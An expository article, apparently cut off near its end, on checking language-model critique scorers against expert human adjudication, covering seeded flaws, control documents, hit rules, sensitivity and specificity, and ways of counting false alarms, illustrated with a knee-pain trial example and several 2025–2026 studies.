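# Validating automated critique scorers against expert human adjudication

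## What a critique scorer decides and why it has to be checked

Language models now review scientific papers, program code and clinical trial reports. A good reviewer states the real flaws it can see and does not invent others, a property called candour. To measure it, researchers insert an error into a document, ask a model for a critique, and check whether the critique names the error. They also ask for critiques of unaltered documents and check whether the model alleges a flaw anyway. A second language model usually reads the critiques and records the results. If it misreads the critiques, the figures for the first model will be wrong too.

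### One trial report, four outcomes

Suppose a researcher has a two-page report of a knee-pain drug trial. In the sound version, a computer-generated random list assigned 120 patients to drug or placebo, and a pharmacist kept the list hidden from the nurses who enrolled them. The researcher rewrites one passage so that patients born on odd dates get the drug and those born on even dates get the placebo, but leaves "randomised" in the title. A nurse who knows a patient's birthday now knows the group in advance, and can quietly turn away a frail patient who would have received the drug.

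The broken randomisation step is a seeded flaw, an error deliberately added to a document, so the researcher knows what it is and where it is. The untouched version is the control, which the researcher believes is sound. The researcher also writes an answer key, a description of the seeded flaw used to score critiques. Here it might read: "Allocation by birth date is predictable, so enrolling staff could steer patients between groups."

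The language model under test, called the critic model, receives one version at a time and writes its criticism in free text. This can have four outcomes.

| Version | What the critique contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | "Staff could tell from the birth date which group a patient would join." | Hit |
| Flawed | A remark on the short follow-up, nothing on allocation | Miss |
| Control | "The enrolling nurses had access to the allocation list." (They did not.) | False alarm |
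| Control | A summary of the trial, with no alleged flaw | Correct silence |

A critic model's hit rate is the share of seeded flaws it names across many documents. Its false-alarm rate is the share of controls on which it alleges a flaw that is not there. The critique scorer, or scorer, is the language model that reads each critique and records the outcome.

Without correct items as controls, a test would reward a model for rejecting everything. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of hardware modules (short programs that describe digital circuits). Each pair had one correct and one buggy module, and the models judged one module at a time. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%, so GPT-4.1 looks slightly better on buggy modules alone. But GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. Together, the twelve models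 rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

A verdict alone is not enough either, because a model can call a document flawed for the wrong reason. In Mahmud's audit of the explanations, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. Somebody has to compare the flaws alleged in the critique with the real ones, and this takes judgement when the critique is free text.

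The test materials can also be faulty, and a scorer that applies a bad answer key perfectly still gives a wrong result. Mahmud found that in six of the initial 120 pairs, the "buggy" module worked exactly like the correct one and failed its test only because of simulator quirks. Those six pairs had produced half of all the recorded misses. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test built on published machine-learning experiments, guards against this by showing people the original and altered designs side by side. They choose the sounder one, then learn what the flaw was and judge it valid, ambiguous or invalid.

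### Errors about the document and errors about the critique

A critic model makes errors about the document, such as overlooking the birth dates or inventing a leak of the allocation list, while the scorer makes errors about the critique. The two are easy to confuse because both affect the same hit rate.

A critique of the flawed trial report might ask the authors to "describe the randomisation in more detail". A scorer might record a hit because the critique mentions randomisation, which is the subject of the answer key. Clinical trial experts would probably reject that hit, since a request for detail does not point out that staff could predict the groups. Recording a hit that experts reject is called over-crediting. Another critique might remark that anyone at the front desk with a calendar could have picked who got the drug. This describes the seeded flaw exactly but shares almost no words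 with the answer key. A scorer that fails to record a hit here is under-crediting.

The same happens on controls. Suppose nine patients dropped out of the sound trial and the paper gives no reason. A critic model that objects has found a real weakness that nobody planted, but a scorer that treats every objection to a control as an invention will wrongly record a false alarm. A scorer can also accept a confident but false claim about the statistics. In all these cases, the critic model's recorded performance changes even though its behavior does not.

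To find such errors, researchers need expert adjudication, a ruling by people who know the subject on whether a critique contains a hit or a false alarm. With expert rulings in hand, two fractions describe the scorer:

- **Scorer sensitivity** = cases that both the experts and the scorer mark positive ÷ all cases that the experts mark positive.
- **Scorer specificity** = cases that both the experts and the scorer mark negative ÷ all cases that the experts mark negative.

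"Positive" means "contains the hit" when the scorer is judging hits, and "contains a false alarm" when it is judging false alarms. The scorer therefore has one sensitivity and specificity for hits and another pair for false alarms, and good values for hits are no evidence of good values for false alarms. For hits, failing to credit one that is present lowers sensitivity, and crediting one that is absent lowers specificity.

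In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 preprints from astrophysics and machine learning and collected reviews from twelve AI systems. A panel of three language models ruled on whether each review had detected each error. For one astrophysics paper, one of the study's authors made the same rulings without knowing the panel's verdicts or which system had written which review. The panel and the author agreed on 127 of 132 rulings. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the author rejected. The detection rates for that paper were 34.8% by the panel's rulings and 31.1% by the author's, which correspond to 46 and 41 detections. Measured against the author's rulings as the expert standard, the panel's sensitivity was 100% (41/41) and its specificity was about 94.5% (86/91).

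*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) contains a similar check in software security. Two doctoral students independently ruled on 50 findings, and the model scorer agreed with them on 48. This 96% agreement is the same as in astrophysics, but the disagreements were in the opposite direction, with the scorer rejecting two matches that the students accepted. Two disagreements here and five in astrophysics are too few to say much about either scorer in general, but they show why a single agreement figure is not enough. The astrophysics scorer raised hit rates, while the security scorer lowered them.

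### From human raters to model scorers

Medical journals used seeded flaws to test human reviewers before researchers used them to test automated ones. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal sent 607 peer reviewers three published trial reports with nine major errors added. The reviewers found 2.6 of them on average.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, already contains much of the present design for model-written criticism. The team trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that comments on code, to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. They paid contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. After each insertion, the contractor wrote an explanation of the bug as if they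 had caught it in code review, and this explanation served as an answer key. To keep the bugs difficult, the team asked contractors to confirm that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

Contractors also did the scoring. They saw four critiques of the same code at once, without knowing who or what had written them, and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7, with 4 for "I'm unsure". The questions covered whether the critique pointed out the particular bug in the description, missed any clear and severe problem, contained a nitpick, or contained a fake problem. McAleese and colleagues kept these scores separate because a critique that describes a serious bug correctly but adds one false claim is hard to rank against one that raises two trivial points and gets both right. An overall mark would hide which kind of critique a model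 tends to write. No contractor rated their own critiques in the evaluation, since contractors typically gave these higher marks than independent raters did.

On code with inserted bugs, the raters agreed significantly more on whether a critique included the known bug than on whether it invented a problem, nitpicked or was comprehensive (measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance agreement). McAleese and colleagues also measured how often two raters preferred the same critique overall. Raters often disagreed on ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code, where they had no reference bug, and agreed significantly more on code with an inserted bug and its description. The description may not account for all of this difference, because the code and the bugs also differed. Still, both results fit McAleese and colleagues' explanation that a clearly identified bug gives raters something concrete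 to judge against. Raters have no such description for a problem that a critic model has made up.

The study also found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and that models that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones. The team built a search procedure with an adjustable bonus for length, so they could choose between longer critiques that covered more and shorter ones with fewer spurious claims. They did not know which balance was best for training. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, saw a similar pattern after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught 71 of them and made 512 comments, while the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30 and made 125. Litvak did not measure how many of those comments were false alarms.

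Both of CriticGPT's main test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so the ratings for fake problems came from flawed code and not from the controls described above. The human raters were also an imperfect standard. *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem that the model has hallucinated.

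McAleese and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of the contractors to evaluate how CriticGPT would perform without training on the tampered code. This variant did so badly that they presented no human ratings for it. Relying on GPT-4 seems reasonable when the gap is large, but if the gap were small, a reader would want to know how closely GPT-4's ratings followed the contractors'.

Language models now do most of this scoring, mainly because there are so many judgments to make. Zubeldia and colleagues needed 4,084 rulings on detection alone, and stopped their human check after one paper because the annotation was so laborious. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 713 paper-error pairs in which models insert the errors and an automated metric scores the answers. After several attempts in which the matching method was too crude, Litvak had a language model match every comment against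 the planted errors and spot-checked a few cases.

Human checks of this kind may well be the exception. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveys 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, a neighbouring field where researchers need to determine whether a model's answers are correct. Of these, 61 used an automated judge, most often a language model, and only 14 of the 61 checked that judge against people. The proportion may be different for critique scorers, because judging critiques is a different task from judging answers.

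### What a validation has to answer

*Does the scorer agree with experts on hits?* The answer key helps here, and the two checks above are encouraging but limited. A validation has to report both sensitivity and specificity, because a scorer that credits vague remarks needs a different fix from one that rejects valid points because of unusual wording.

The evidence is thinnest on whether a critique scorer agrees with experts about false alarms. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the correlation between pairs of model judges was 0.90 to 0.93 when they ruled on detections. It fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when they ruled on whether general objections to clean papers were false. With that much disagreement, the models cannot all agree with the experts, and nobody compared those rulings with a human's.

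If a scorer's sensitivity or specificity differs from one critic model to another, it has differential error, and it can favour one model over another even when its average accuracy is high. For instance, a scorer that struggles with indirect phrasing will give too few hits to a critic model that hedges but not to a blunt one. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for one possible cause, judges favouring reviews by models from their own company, and found no sign of it. They note that their test could not detect a preference shared by all three judges, such as a liking for a certain style of prose, but they expect such a preference to affect every system alike. It would do so only if every system wrote in that style to the same degree. To find out whether a scorer's errors differ between critic models, researchers have to compare it with experts separately for each one.

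## Deciding whether a critique found the planted flaw

Comparing a scorer with experts makes sense only if both use the same definition of a hit. If an expert rejects a vague remark that the scorer accepts, the scorer may have misread the remark, or the two may define a hit differently. A hit rule sets the definition in advance and belongs next to the answer key in both the scorer's prompt and the experts' instructions.

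The measured hit rate can depend entirely on what counts as finding the flaw. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six language models short claims about customer retention, advertising returns and disease prevalence, some with fabricated statistics, and asked for a statistical review of each. All six models criticised every claim, including the sound ones. One fabrication was an impossibly small p-value from a permutation test. Such a test compares the real result with results from reshuffled data, so with 1,000 reshuffles it cannot give a p-value much below 0.001. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have a hit rate of 100% on this flaw if any criticism counted as a hit, but it scored 0% because Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the flaw.

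### What a hit rule has to settle

A critique can mention where a seeded flaw is, why it is a flaw, or what it can lead to without mentioning the other two. In the knee-pain trial, the flaw is in the sentence on birth dates. It is a flaw because staff can predict which group a patient will join, and they can then make the drug look better than it is by keeping frail patients off it.

A rule that only requires a critique to locate the flaw is easy to apply, but it gives credit for objecting to the right sentence for a bad reason. Requiring the right reason is a better test of whether the critic model understood the problem, which is usually what researchers want to know. Also requiring the critique to state the flaw's consequence seems too strict to me for most purposes, since a competent reviewer may leave it out as obvious.

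*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* counts an audit tool's finding as a match for a known vulnerability only if the finding explains both the root cause and the conditions under which the problem arises. One test item is a login function that returns the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, to keep attackers from learning who has an account. However, the function runs an extra password computation only when the user exists, so the longer response time reveals which users exist. Competing tools listed common login weaknesses but missed the timing difference, so they received no credit, though they might have received it under a rule that required only the right general topic.

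Hedged remarks are harder to judge. "You may want to check whether staff could foresee the assignments" gives the right reason, but as a suggestion. Human reviewers often write this way out of politeness, and an author who followed the suggestion would find the flaw. But a critic model could suggest checking everything and never commit to a criticism. A workable compromise is to judge how specific the remark is and ignore its tone. The suggestion above identifies what might be wrong, whereas "please check the randomisation" fits almost any trial report.

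The same idea helps with vague remarks, because the scorer can check whether a remark would apply equally well to the sound version of the document. "Some bias cannot be ruled out" applies to both versions, so it is no evidence that the critic model found the flaw. This test fails when a critique points to the right place but gives the wrong diagnosis. For example, a complaint that assigning people by birth date produces groups of unequal size applies only to the flawed version, but an author who acted on it would even out the groups and leave the assignments predictable. The rule therefore has to state separately that a wrong diagnosis does not count.

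Partial credit can also handle the cases in between, but it makes the hit rate harder to interpret. A score of 50% could mean that the critic model fully explained half of the flaws or half-explained all of them. Sensitivity and specificity also require yes-or-no judgments. It is often better for the scorer to record place, reason, consequence and hedging separately, and for the researcher to apply the hit rule afterwards. Anyone who prefers a different rule can then recalculate the hit rate without rescoring the critiques. *SciReview*, a benchmark in which domain experts plant conceptual errors in research texts and write a rationale for each, evaluates models under five scoring regimes.

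### Two rules applied to five critiques

Suppose five critic models each review the flawed knee-pain report, and a researcher scores their critiques under two rules.

- **Strict rule:** record a hit only if the critique points to allocation by birth date and states, as a definite flaw, that staff could know a patient's group in advance.
- **Lenient rule:** record a hit if the critique raises any doubt about how patients ended up in one group or the other.

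| Critique | What it contains | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because the group depends on birth date, staff know it before they enrol the patient." | Right place and reason | Hit | Hit |
| "You may want to check whether nurses could foresee a patient's group." | Right reason, hedged, no place | Miss | Hit |
| "Nurses could have kept frail patients off the drug, which would flatter its results." | Consequence only | Miss | Hit |
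| "Splitting patients by odd and even birth dates may give groups of unequal size." | Right place, wrong diagnosis | Miss | Hit |
| "As in many trials, some bias cannot be ruled out." | Vague remark | Miss | Miss |

The hit rate is 20% under the strict rule and 80% under the lenient one, although the critiques are identical.

A clinical trial expert's rulings would probably fall between the strict and lenient rules. When a pharmacist keeps a random list hidden, nurses cannot foresee the groups or steer patients between them, so the hedged critique and the one about frail patients both describe a problem specific to the flawed version. If the expert accepts those two along with the fully correct critique, the hit rate is 60%. Against these rulings, a scorer that follows the strict rule perfectly has a sensitivity of 33% (1/3) and a specificity of 100% (2/2), while one that follows the lenient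 rule perfectly has a sensitivity of 100% (3/3) and a specificity of 50% (1/2).

The researcher needs a better rule here, for instance one that accepts any claim, hedged or not, that staff could know or influence a patient's group. A more capable model would not help, because neither scorer has misread anything. To tell a bad rule from a bad scorer, researchers can ask experts whether each critique meets the written rule and whether, in their own judgment, it found the flaw. If the experts disagree with the scorer on the first question, that points to scorer error. If the experts' two answers differ, the rule is at fault.

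### What the checks against people found

Pradhan and Goley checked their scorer using a fairly strict rule. One of their fabricated claims reported a retention estimate from a sample of 2,400 with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. At a retention rate of 75%, a sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that the reported interval was 50 to 60 times too narrow, so its critique clearly found the planted flaw.

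The scorer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the reviews into three groups: those that named the specific flaw, those that raised only other concerns, and those that raised none. One of the two authors labelled 100 reviews using the same definitions and answer key, without seeing the scorer's labels. The author and the scorer agreed on 95 reviews, labelling 39 as naming the flaw and 56 as raising only other concerns. The author labelled the remaining five as naming the flaw, but the scorer did not. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.90.

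Measured against the author's labels, the scorer had a sensitivity of 89% (39/44) and a specificity of 100% (56/56). Its hit rate in this sample was 39%, compared with 44% by the author's count, so Pradhan and Goley treat their published hit rates as lower bounds.

The perfect specificity is weak evidence that the scorer doesn't over-credit critiques that miss a real flaw. The sample covered six ways of presenting a claim, three of which contained no fabrication. If each supplied about a sixth of the 100 reviews, about 50 reviews had no planted flaw to find. The author judged 44 of the remaining 50 or so to be hits, so only about six would have tested whether the scorer over-credits a miss.

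The code-auditing check probably had too few hits. The two doctoral students labelled a random sample of 50 findings from five tools. The tools had reported 912 findings on the vulnerable functions and correctly explained 122 vulnerabilities, counting each tool separately. If each explanation corresponds to one matching finding, a random 50 would include only about seven accepted matches. With the two matches that the scorer rejected, its sensitivity would be about 78% (7/9), despite the 96% agreement. This rough estimate rests on very few cases, so the true figure could be quite different.

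*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* also reports that its researchers reread every match the scorer had accepted and found one that was wrong. This check is efficient because accepted matches are a small share of all findings, and it removes nearly all over-crediting from the reported hit rates. It does not catch correct matches that the scorer refused. For their own tool, Creed, the researchers went through all 11 recorded misses and traced two to the scorer. Creed had therefore explained 41 of the 50 vulnerabilities, although its published figure stayed at 39. The paper describes no similar review of the other tools' misses, so raising only Creed's figure would have made the comparison unfair.

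Both of these scorers were too strict, while the astrophysics panel in the previous section was too generous. Researchers therefore cannot assume a recorded hit rate is a lower bound until they have checked their own scorer.

#### Finer questions

Agreement seems to fall as the questions become more detailed. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of how to solve programming contest problems rather than critiques, but their scorer similarly compared free text with an expert's reference. As the human standard, one International Olympiad in Informatics medallist labelled 22 explanations by two models without knowing which model wrote each one. In 18 of the 22 cases (82%), the scorer, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the medallist on whether the proposed algorithm was correct.

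The expert judged seven of the explanations incorrect. On these, the scorer agreed with the expert about why the algorithm was wrong in apparently five cases (71%) and about how severe the error was in three (43%), a difference of only two cases. The 71% is weak evidence of skill because the expert attributed five of the seven failures to a wrong algorithm and two to a sound but slow one. A scorer that always answered "wrong algorithm" would have agreed with the expert just as often.

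Still, the direction is plausible, because the reference solution helps a scorer detect that an algorithm is wrong but contains no scale for severity. Hadhoud and colleagues treat the severity labels as exploratory. Until there is better evidence, a hit rule should probably not depend on whether the critique rates the flaw as serious.

#### Soft doubts

Another check by Pradhan and Goley suggests that hedged remarks are hard for automated scorers to detect. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 read the reasoning that models wrote while weighing several sources and record whether the reasoning questioned a particular source. In a sample of 100, one of the authors found 24 cases of questioning. The scorer caught 13 of them, a sensitivity of 54%, and missed 11 that were subtle caveats and mild scepticism. It also recorded questioning in eight cases where the author found none.

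The scorer's total of 21 was close to the author's 24 because errors in the two directions largely cancelled out. Comparing only the overall rates would have made the scorer look nearly perfect. A critique scorer may do better, since critiques are usually more explicit than a model's working notes. But researchers who credit hedged remarks should include plenty of them in their validation sample.

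### Why scorers refuse good hits and credit bad ones

None of these studies sorted its scorer's errors by cause, but some causes are easy to see from the task itself.

A scorer may under-credit a critique that describes the flaw in different words from the answer key. Suppose the key for the retention claim reads "confidence interval too narrow for the sample size", and a critique says "with 2,400 customers, chance alone could move this figure by almost two points either way". The critique has found the flaw, but it doesn't mention an interval or its width, so the scorer has to do some arithmetic to see that both statements conflict with the same number.

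A narrow answer key makes this worse, because it usually describes the flaw only as the person who planted it saw it. Hadhoud and colleagues acknowledge that they used one reference solution per problem even though several valid strategies exist. The code-auditing scorer, by contrast, had the public description of the vulnerability, the developers' note on the fix, and the changed code. Researchers can similarly widen a key by collecting a first batch of real critiques and adding acceptable wordings, along with near misses that the scorer should reject. Adding too many would be a mistake, since an unrelated remark could match any of them by accident.

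Flaws described by their consequence are harder to score, because different flaws can have the same consequence. "The drug will look better than it is" could refer to predictable group assignments, but also to selective dropout or to assessors who knew which patients got the drug. A scorer that doesn't count this remark as a hit may well be right. The remark about nurses keeping frail patients off the drug describes how the harm would come about, so a hit rule can accept it while rejecting remarks that give only the consequence.

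Over-crediting often starts with shared keywords, as in the earlier example of the request for more detail on the randomisation. Hadhoud and colleagues offer some evidence that shared subject matter is a poor guide to correctness. Their expert labelled the general technique in each explanation, such as greedy search, and compared it with the technique in the reference solution. The techniques matched in 13 of the 22 explanations, but at least one of those was wrong, and some explanations that used a different technique were correct.

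The more irrelevant allegations a critique lists, the more chances a scorer has to mistake one for the planted flaw. If the scorer wrongly matches 2% of irrelevant allegations, a critique with eight of them has a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of being wrongly credited with finding the flaw.

Even when the scorer reads every finding correctly, a long list can earn undeserved credit. The code-auditing team also ran each tool on the repaired version of every function. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning produced 384 findings on the 50 vulnerable functions, and it still described the original vulnerability in 10 of the 50 repaired ones. Creed, with 310 findings, did so in six, and a tool with 141 findings never did. When a tool reports the same flaw before and after the repair, its report is weak evidence that it detected the flaw.

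One remedy is to count a hit only if the critic model names the flaw in the flawed version and does not claim to find it in the control. Under this paired rule, extended reasoning falls from 34 hits to 26 and Creed from 39 to 33, while the tool with 141 findings keeps all 27 of its hits. The rule applies the test for vague remarks, but it requires a second critique for every document.

Another remedy is to score only the first few findings. Creed gets 23 hits if only its first finding counts, 34 with the first two, and 39 with the whole list. But none of the tools ranked its findings, so a cap partly measures the order in which a tool listed them. The cap would be fairer if the prompt told every critic model to put its most serious finding first.

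### The clinical trial study of October 2026

These questions also matter for a recent study with much larger claims, in which a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested 15 language models on clinical trial manuscripts with seeded flaws and posted the results as a medRxiv preprint. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that part of the material came from the 2008 experiment with 607 peer reviewers described earlier. The rest was randomised trials from 2026 with the same 14 types of error. The team added these trials because the models might have memorised the older papers. Two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored every review blind against a fixed answer key.

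The human reviewers found about 27% of the errors. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors in the 2008 manuscripts and up to 99% in the 58 newer trials. The weakest model found more than half.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, however the critiques are scored. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point to *Science*, noting that a language model does not stop early. The models could also use reporting standards that were less common in 2008.

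Neither Гоменюк nor GeekWeek mentions whether a human checked the two judges' rulings. Blind scoring can keep a judge from favouring a model by name, but not from misreading a critique. The reports also don't state whether the Claude judges rescored the human reviews. If they did not, the 27% and 96% figures may be based on different rules for what counts as a hit.

Scorer error is still very unlikely to explain the whole gap. For a model that actually found 27% of the errors to score 96%, the judges would have to credit about 95% of its misses, and no scorer described above came close to that. Scorer error could, however, explain small differences between the models. Гоменюк gives GPT-6.1 Sol 94%, a few points behind Opus 5.5, and in Pradhan and Goley's sample the scorer and the human differed by five points on the hit rate alone. The leading model also comes from the same company as both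 judges.

A scorer that rejected 11% of real hits, as Pradhan and Goley's did, and never credited a miss could not give any model more than 89%. Scores in Rust's study were higher than that, so its judges must have rejected a smaller share of real hits, credited some misses, or both. An expert in trial methods could tell which by rereading a sample of their rulings.

An answer key doesn't help interpret the study's other result, that the models reported flaws in 14% to 29% of the unaltered controls. Some of their objections concerned papers in *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The most common objection was that the conclusions went beyond the results. GeekWeek describes such objections as real methodological weaknesses in one passage and lists the 14% to 29% as false alarms in another.

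## Deciding whether an objection is a false alarm

When a critic model objects that a trial's conclusions go beyond its results, the objection may be fair or invented. If the trial is a control, no answer key shows which it is. Scoring a hit only requires comparing the critique with the key, but scoring an objection to a control requires checking whether the objection is true, which takes knowledge of the subject. People find this harder too. The raters of CriticGPT's comments agreed less about invented problems than about the inserted bug.

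### What a scorer loses without a key

Research on grading answers suggests how much a missing answer key matters. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the six models then marked the same answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference.

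GPT-4o's agreement with the experts depended on whether it could answer the question itself. On questions it had answered correctly, Cohen's kappa was 0.46 without a reference answer and 0.59 with a human one. On questions it had got wrong, kappa was 0.16 without a reference, 0.13 with its own answer as the reference and 0.81 with a human one. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, did better with human references than GPT-4o did without them.

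All five judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer more of these questions without help. But newer critic models probably also raise harder objections, so a scorer may still get some that it couldn't have settled on its own.

A judge given a wrong reference can do worse than one given no reference. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had a combined kappa of 0.46 with no reference. With a reference that people had altered to contain a mistake, kappa fell to 0.21, and the judges often marked correct answers as wrong. Telling the scorer "this document contains no flaws" works like giving it a reference, so if a control does have a flaw, the scorer may well reject a sound objection to it. It seems safer to leave the document's status out of the prompt and ask only whether the objection is true.

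### Five kinds of objection

Many objections neither invent a flaw nor find a real one, so experts need more than two categories. Five categories cover most of what a critic model might write about the sound version of the knee-pain trial.

| Category | Example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Invented flaw | "The enrolling nurses had access to the allocation list." | False alarm |
| Real flaw nobody planted | "Nine patients dropped out and the report does not say why." | Sound objection |
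| True but trivial remark | "The abstract rounds the average age and the table does not." | Not a false alarm |
| Matter of taste | "A 100-point pain scale would have been nicer than a 10-point one." | Not a false alarm |
| Request for more work | "The authors should repeat the trial in patients with hip pain." | Not a false alarm |

The last three rulings hold only if the critique doesn't overstate the point. If a critic model writes "the trial is invalid because it left out patients with hip pain", the omission is real but doesn't make the trial invalid. An objection can therefore be a false alarm either because it misstates the document or because it draws a conclusion that doesn't follow.

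The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which kinds of feedback researchers count as false alarms. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses human experts' rulings on 5,973 pieces of feedback that six language models wrote about faulty student programs. The experts marked 362 as incorrect and 91 as hallucinated, meaning that they referred to code the student had not written. Together these make up 7.6% of the feedback. Another 755 items suggested improvements to code quality, and 145 were redundant, such as explanations of what the code does. Jain and colleagues count both groups as valid, but counting them as false alarms would triple the rate to 22.7%.

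Some objections are hard to classify without knowing the field. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI reviewers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

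Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its climate models. The paper describes the correction in its methods, so a scorer that reads the whole text can reject the objection. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper left out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but the expert called the objection irrelevant because the collaboration at CERN keeps them internal and nobody expects the authors to publish them. Reading the paper more carefully would not help a scorer reject this objection.

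The second kind of problem seems to be more common. When the scientists commented on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, they mentioned ignorance of a field's norms 54 times and overly harsh or out-of-scope demands 46 times. They mentioned 37 cases in which the AI reviewer called something missing that was in the paper.

Experts also disagree about which criticisms are wrong. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and gave the same verdict on correctness for 85.8% of them. Most of this agreement was on the 743 criticisms they both accepted. They both rejected only about 36 and split on the other 129, so when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. Some of these splits may be about clarity, since the instructions also required a correct criticism to make its point clearly.

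The scientists agreed 59.9% of the time on whether a correct criticism was significant, marginal or not significant. This is a good reason to record overstated objections separately from untrue ones, because judging whether an objection is overstated means deciding how much a point matters.

### Three ways to count

Researchers can count false alarms per control, per document or per comment. The per-control rate is the false-alarm rate used so far. The per-document figure is the average number of false alarms in a document's critique, and the per-comment rate is the share of objections that are false alarms.

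These measures can rank the same two systems differently. Zubeldia and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 15 clean machine learning papers, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions.

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 131 | 69 |
| Ruled false | 12 | 9 |
| False alarms per document | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| False share of comments | 9.2% | 13.0% |

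With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 made fewer false allegations, but they made up a larger share of its comments because the prompt roughly halved the number of general objections, which the adjudicators rarely ruled false. Neither the number of false allegations nor their share of comments determines the per-control rate, which is the share of control papers that drew at least one false alarm. The 12 false alarms could all concern one paper or be spread over 12, so that rate could be anywhere from 7% to 80%.

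The same choice arises in radiology's free-response studies, in which a radiologist marks as many suspicious spots on a scan as they like. Analysts can report either the average number of false marks per scan or the share of normal scans with at least one false mark.

The per-control rate is a sensible headline figure for candour because a critic model cannot lower it by padding critiques with true but trivial remarks, as it can with the per-comment rate. However, the per-control rate does not distinguish a critique with one false allegation from a critique with ten, so a report should also give the average number of false allegations per document. The per-comment rate is most useful to an author who wants to know how far to trust each point in a critique.

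Results also depend on what researchers leave out before they count. Zubeldia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 pick out the clear allegations in each review and drop points that were low-confidence or open to interpretation, so many hedged doubts and matters of taste would never have reached the adjudicators. A study that kept them could report quite different rates for the same reviews.

### Controls with flaws of their own

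Published papers are a convenient source of controls, but many contain mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to build a checker that looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. They ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them, with an average of 4.7 per paper.

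The researchers then checked 316 of the flagged mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be substantive, meaning the mistake could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. One paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. Another contained a theorem that was false as stated, which one of the researchers showed with a counterexample.

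If these papers served as controls, a critic model could name any of the 263 mistakes without raising a false alarm.

The 60 papers were probably worse than average, because Bianchi and colleagues drew them from papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, which was 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. The researchers also verified the flagged mistakes themselves with the checker's explanations in view, which may have made them more inclined to agree. But the checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted in other papers, so it must have missed many real ones too. Running such a checker over candidate controls is worthwhile, but some mistakes will remain.

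Many of the 53 rejected flags came from faulty text extraction. In one case, the software lost a square root sign and the checker objected to the resulting formula. A critic model that makes this objection has reported what was in its input, so researchers should inspect that input before counting the objection against the model.

Journal reviews don't list all of a paper's real flaws either. In Kim and colleagues' study, about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews. The scientists rated 81.8% of these as correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had also raised. If a scorer rejected every criticism missing from the human reviews, about four in five of those rejections would be wrong. However, the manuscripts had not yet been peer reviewed, so they presumably had more flaws left to find than published papers do.

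### Auditing apparent false alarms

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, offer a way to sort such cases, which they developed for a related task. They altered one claim in a set of source passages, for example changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Three language models answered questions using the altered passages, then checked the answers against the originals.

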